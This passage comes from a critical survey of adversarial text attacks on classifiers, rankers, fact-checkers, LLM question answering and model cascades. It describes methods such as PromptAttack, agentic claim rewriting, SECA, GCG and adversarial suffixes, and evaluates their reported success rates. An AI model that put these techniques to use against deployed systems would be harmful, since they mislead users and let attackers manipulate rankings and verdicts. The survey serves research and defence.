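| Llama 3 8B | 34.9 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9 | 42.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 |

The paper's text gives a 124 percent increase for GPT-3.5, but a rise from 37 to 46 percent is a 24 percent increase. The rates also cover only requests that the attacker could use during the search, so the altered descriptions may do worse on new requests.

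Asking ChatGPT to rewrite the description without any search made little difference. Vicuna's rate rose only to 6.8 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell to 32.2 percent. Feedback from the victim model therefore seems to matter, but Chen, Gao and colleagues did not test how much of the gain comes from the word ranking. They report that average perplexity rose by less than 50 percent but give no similarity scores. Rewriting the altered descriptions as a defence lowered Vicuna's rate from 99 to 54 percent.

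### One word in a ranked document

In *One Word is Enough* (January 2026), Karmakar, Saha and colleagues tried to raise a document's place in search results with a single word. They attacked two ranking models, a BERT-based model and monoT5, which reorder 100 documents that a simpler method has already found.

The attack uses the same word wherever it makes the change. It averages the counter-fitted embeddings of the words in the search query and takes the vocabulary word closest to that average. The selection step only has to find a place for it, and Karmakar and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Two are simple rules. One puts the word at the start of the document, and the other substitutes it for the most similar word already there. The third needs white-box access and keeps a ranking. It computes a loss that measures how far the document is from outscoring its competitors, then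 ranks each token t_i, with embedding e_i, by

I(t_i) = ‖∂Loss/∂e_i‖².

The attack tries inserting the word at each of the 20 highest-ranked positions and keeps the best result. The table gives success rates for two sets of queries, from 2019 and 2020.

| Where the word goes | BERT, 2019 (%) | BERT, 2020 (%) | monoT5, 2019 (%) | monoT5, 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56.6 | 44.2 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
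| In place of the most similar word | 38.1 | 30.9 | 53.8 | 45.5 |
| At the best position by gradient | 91.0 | 87.1 | 65.2 | 59.5 |

The simple rules succeeded around 50 percent of the time, but any rise in rank counted as a success, even from 60th place to 59th. Inserting an unrelated word would probably also raise some documents by chance, but Karmakar and colleagues did not test this. On average, putting the word at the start raised documents by 4 to 9 places, and the gradient method raised them by 8 to 13. Documents ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to move. Far fewer attacks would probably meet Tamber and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires an irrelevant document to rank first.

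The altered documents had average similarities of at least 0.96 to the originals, but the attack changed only 0.7 to 1.5 percent of each text on average, so almost any replacement word would have scored well. Karmakar and colleagues left ranking models based on large language models for future work.

### Asking the victim to write the attack

The attacks described so far change words one at a time. In BAE and BERT-Attack, BERT supplies the replacement words. A language model that follows instructions can also choose which words to change.

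In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced PromptAttack, which asks the victim model to choose what to change and to rewrite the text. The prompt gives the model a text and its correct label, asks for a version that keeps the meaning but that the model would label differently, and adds one of nine instructions for changing the text. One is to replace at most two words with synonyms, another is to change at most two letters, and a third is to add a meaningless username at the end. The attack does not rank words by importance. If a rewrite changes too many words or its BERTScore is too low, the attack returns the original text.

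Against GPT-3.5, PromptAttack succeeded on 75.2 percent of the SST-2 reviews. Adversarial texts that other researchers had made by attacking older or smaller models succeeded on 33.0 percent. When the task was to judge whether two questions had the same meaning, the rates were 39.6 and 14.8 percent. The filter let through some changes in meaning, such as when the attack changed "bad" to "sad" in a review that said a film was no fun "unless you enjoy really bad movies".

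Formento and colleagues later ran the synonym version alone against Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It succeeded on only 0.3 to 3.6 percent of the texts, despite making about 21 queries per text. The 75 percent probably comes from combining several instructions and counting a success if any worked. Formento and colleagues also required a similarity of 0.84 and point out that this attack never uses the victim's answers to improve its next attempt.

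### Rewriting whole claims

In April 2026, Bethany, Choo and colleagues added that feedback in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*. They attacked four systems that check political claims by searching for evidence and then judging whether the claim is true. The attacker sees only the verdict and may try up to ten rewrites per claim. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the whole claim without ranking its words. If the attempt fails, a second copy reads the history of attempts and revises the first one's instructions.

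A rewrite must pass four checks. Two require a minimum similarity score, each from a different encoder. In the third, GPT-4o judges whether the rewrite still makes the same claim, and in the fourth, a smaller model checks that the rewrite reads naturally. The table gives success rates for 500 claims. The last column shows the effect when GPT-4o simplifies each claim before the system checks it.

| System | Best word-level attack (%) | One agent (%) | Two agents (%) | Two agents, claims simplified (%) |
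|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 2.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 20.8 |
| ICL | 3.9 | 20.1 | 30.4 | 10.6 |
| Perplexity | 1.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 58.3 |

ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words. It often found nothing for a rephrased claim, and the researchers counted each of these failures as a wrong answer.

The comparison is unfair to the word-level attacks (TextFooler, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and CLARE). These attacks need probabilities, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate model and then tried the results on the real systems. The researchers also limited each attack to ten queries, although an attacker can query their own surrogate as often as they like. A claim averages 103 characters, or about 17 words, so TextFooler would use up its queries before it had ranked every word. Bethany and colleagues argue from the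 one-agent version that access to the real system isn't the main reason for the gap, but that version had direct access too.

Many rewrites may also have changed the correct verdict. They were 28 to 54 percent longer than the originals and often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". If a senator never voted for a tax, "the senator voted for the tax" is false, but "the senator reportedly voted for the tax" could be true. Three people rated 200 pairs of claims to help set the similarity thresholds, and their agreement on meaning was moderate to good (kappa 0.61). Bethany and colleagues left having people check the successful rewrites to future work.

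### Rephrased questions and unfaithful answers

An August 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues compares word replacement with rephrasing on the same questions. The table gives success rates averaged over 15 combinations of five open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets.

| Attack | How it changes the question | Average success (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, adapted | Replaces words with synonyms | 2 | 0–11 |
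| GCG, adapted | Replaces words, guided by gradients | 11 | 0–27 |
| PAIR, adapted | Rephrases, guided by a judge's score | 21 | 4–48 |
| SECA | Rephrases, guided by token probabilities | 34 | 15–61 |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens at the end | 47 | 6–82 |

Of these attacks, only GCG keeps something like a ranking, since it uses gradients to rank possible replacements, much as HotFlip does. The closest comparison is between GCG and SECA, because both push the model towards the same reply, "Unable to answer". SECA succeeded more often in all 15 combinations. Part of its lead may come from checking throughout its search that the original and rewritten questions are equivalent. GCG uses a similarity score that takes less computation, and it can end up with a question that the final check rejects.

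Sharma and colleagues used only rephrasing against commercial models. SECA, guided by a judge's score instead of token probabilities, succeeded against GPT-5 mini on about 25 percent of questions in two of the datasets and 70 percent in the third, FaithEval. The passages in FaithEval are deliberately false, so the model has to set aside what it learned in training. Against MiniMax-M2.1, the rates ranged from 40 to 57 percent. The paper gives a sample size of 100, but every accuracy for the commercial models is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests 50 questions per dataset. The 70 percent rate would then have a margin of error of about 15 points.

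In about 23 percent of the commercial models' failures, the model refused, hedged or said it lacked information, which is not hallucination in the usual sense. For the open models, the share was 33 to 56 percent, depending on the attack. This is unsurprising, since several of the attacks aimed to produce the response "Unable to answer". Two people who checked 150 examples mostly agreed with the judge about whether answers were faithful (kappas of 0.80 and 0.86), but agreed less often about whether two questions meant the same thing (0.68 and 0.64).

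GPT-5 mini and MiniMax-M2.1 both date from 2025, and Sharma and colleagues left larger reasoning models for later work.

### Learning which replacements work

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the old ranking method and changes only the transformation. It scores each token by deleting it, selects the three with the highest scores, and tries up to 40 replacements for each. A version of BERT proposes the replacements and learns from the victim model's outputs which ones work.

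During training, the attacker replaces tokens at random positions, queries the victim and computes a reward:

r = α × [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X_adv)] + (1 − α) × Sim(X_adv, X).

If A(X_adv | X) is the probability that the network proposes the rewrite X_adv, training moves the network's weights in the direction

r × ∇ log A(X_adv | X),

averaged over a batch of texts. This makes replacements with high rewards more likely in future. It needs the gradient of the attacker's own network but not the victim's, so soft labels are enough. Only about 0.6 million of the network's 109.5 million parameters change.

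The table gives results for attacks on BERT that change only the hypothesis, using two entailment datasets. The untrained version uses the same search with ordinary BERT predictions.

| Texts | Attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.0 | 13 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | Untrained version | 5.7 | 18 | 0.60 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0 | 60 | 0.45 |
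| MNLI | RL-ATTACK | 0.9 | 15 | 0.70 |
| MNLI | Untrained version | 3.0 | 14 | 0.58 |
| MNLI | TextFooler | 9.6 | 78 | 0.57 |

Training lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points, but the untrained version was already strong. The query counts do not include training. For an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, ranking the words uses more than half of the 13 queries.

The attack's main weakness is that its rewrites may not preserve meaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 in these experiments, so the reward ignored similarity, and they acknowledge that the attack has no grammar check. In one successful example, it replaced the full stop after "those people" with the letter "g", producing "those peopleg". TextFooler had to find a synonym that passed several checks, so the lower accuracy under this attack doesn't show that a learned transformation is better at finding valid rewrites.

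Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested RL-ATTACK on GPT-5.4 mini, a language model released in 2026. They measured whether the model gave unsafe answers, so the test doesn't show how easily word substitution can make it mislabel a text or get a fact wrong.

### Cascades of models

Some services save money by sending each request to a small model first. A decision module then judges the answer and passes the request to a larger model if the answer looks unreliable. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, May 2026) attacks these cascades by using gradients to build a string of tokens and adding it to the end of the request. The attack doesn't rank or replace the request's own words. Some parts of the string make the small model answer wrongly, and others make the decision module accept the wrong answer.

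The table shows the effect on a cascade of two open models.

| Component | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cascade | 78.0 | 21.0 |
| Small model | 48.0 | 16.0 |
| Large model on its own | 76.0 | 63.0 |
| Decision module | 86.5 | 18.0 |

The cascade and the large model can give different answers only when the cascade stops early. The difference between their error rates is therefore

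Pr(stop early) × [Pr(small model wrong | stop early) − Pr(large model wrong | stop early)].

After the attack, the cascade was wrong on 79 percent of requests and the large model on 37 percent. The attack makes the small model fail and keeps the requests it gets wrong from being passed to the large one.

Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade makes more errors than its large model alone, even without an attack. Their argument assumes that the large model is at least as accurate as the cascade on requests that stop early. In this case, however, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large model before the attack, which contradicts their claim.

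The attacker can also make the decision module send every request to the large model, which raised costs by up to 149 percent. The strings also worked on other cascades. A string built using open models lowered the accuracy of a cascade of commercial models from 93.5 to 76.0 percent, while the accuracy of the large model on its own fell from 94.5 to 87.0 percent.

Filters that look for unnatural text gave only partial protection. The most effective one checks the number of characters per token, which is lower in a string of odd fragments than in ordinary prose. At its strictest setting, it stopped about 79 percent of the attacks but also interfered with 46 percent of ordinary requests.
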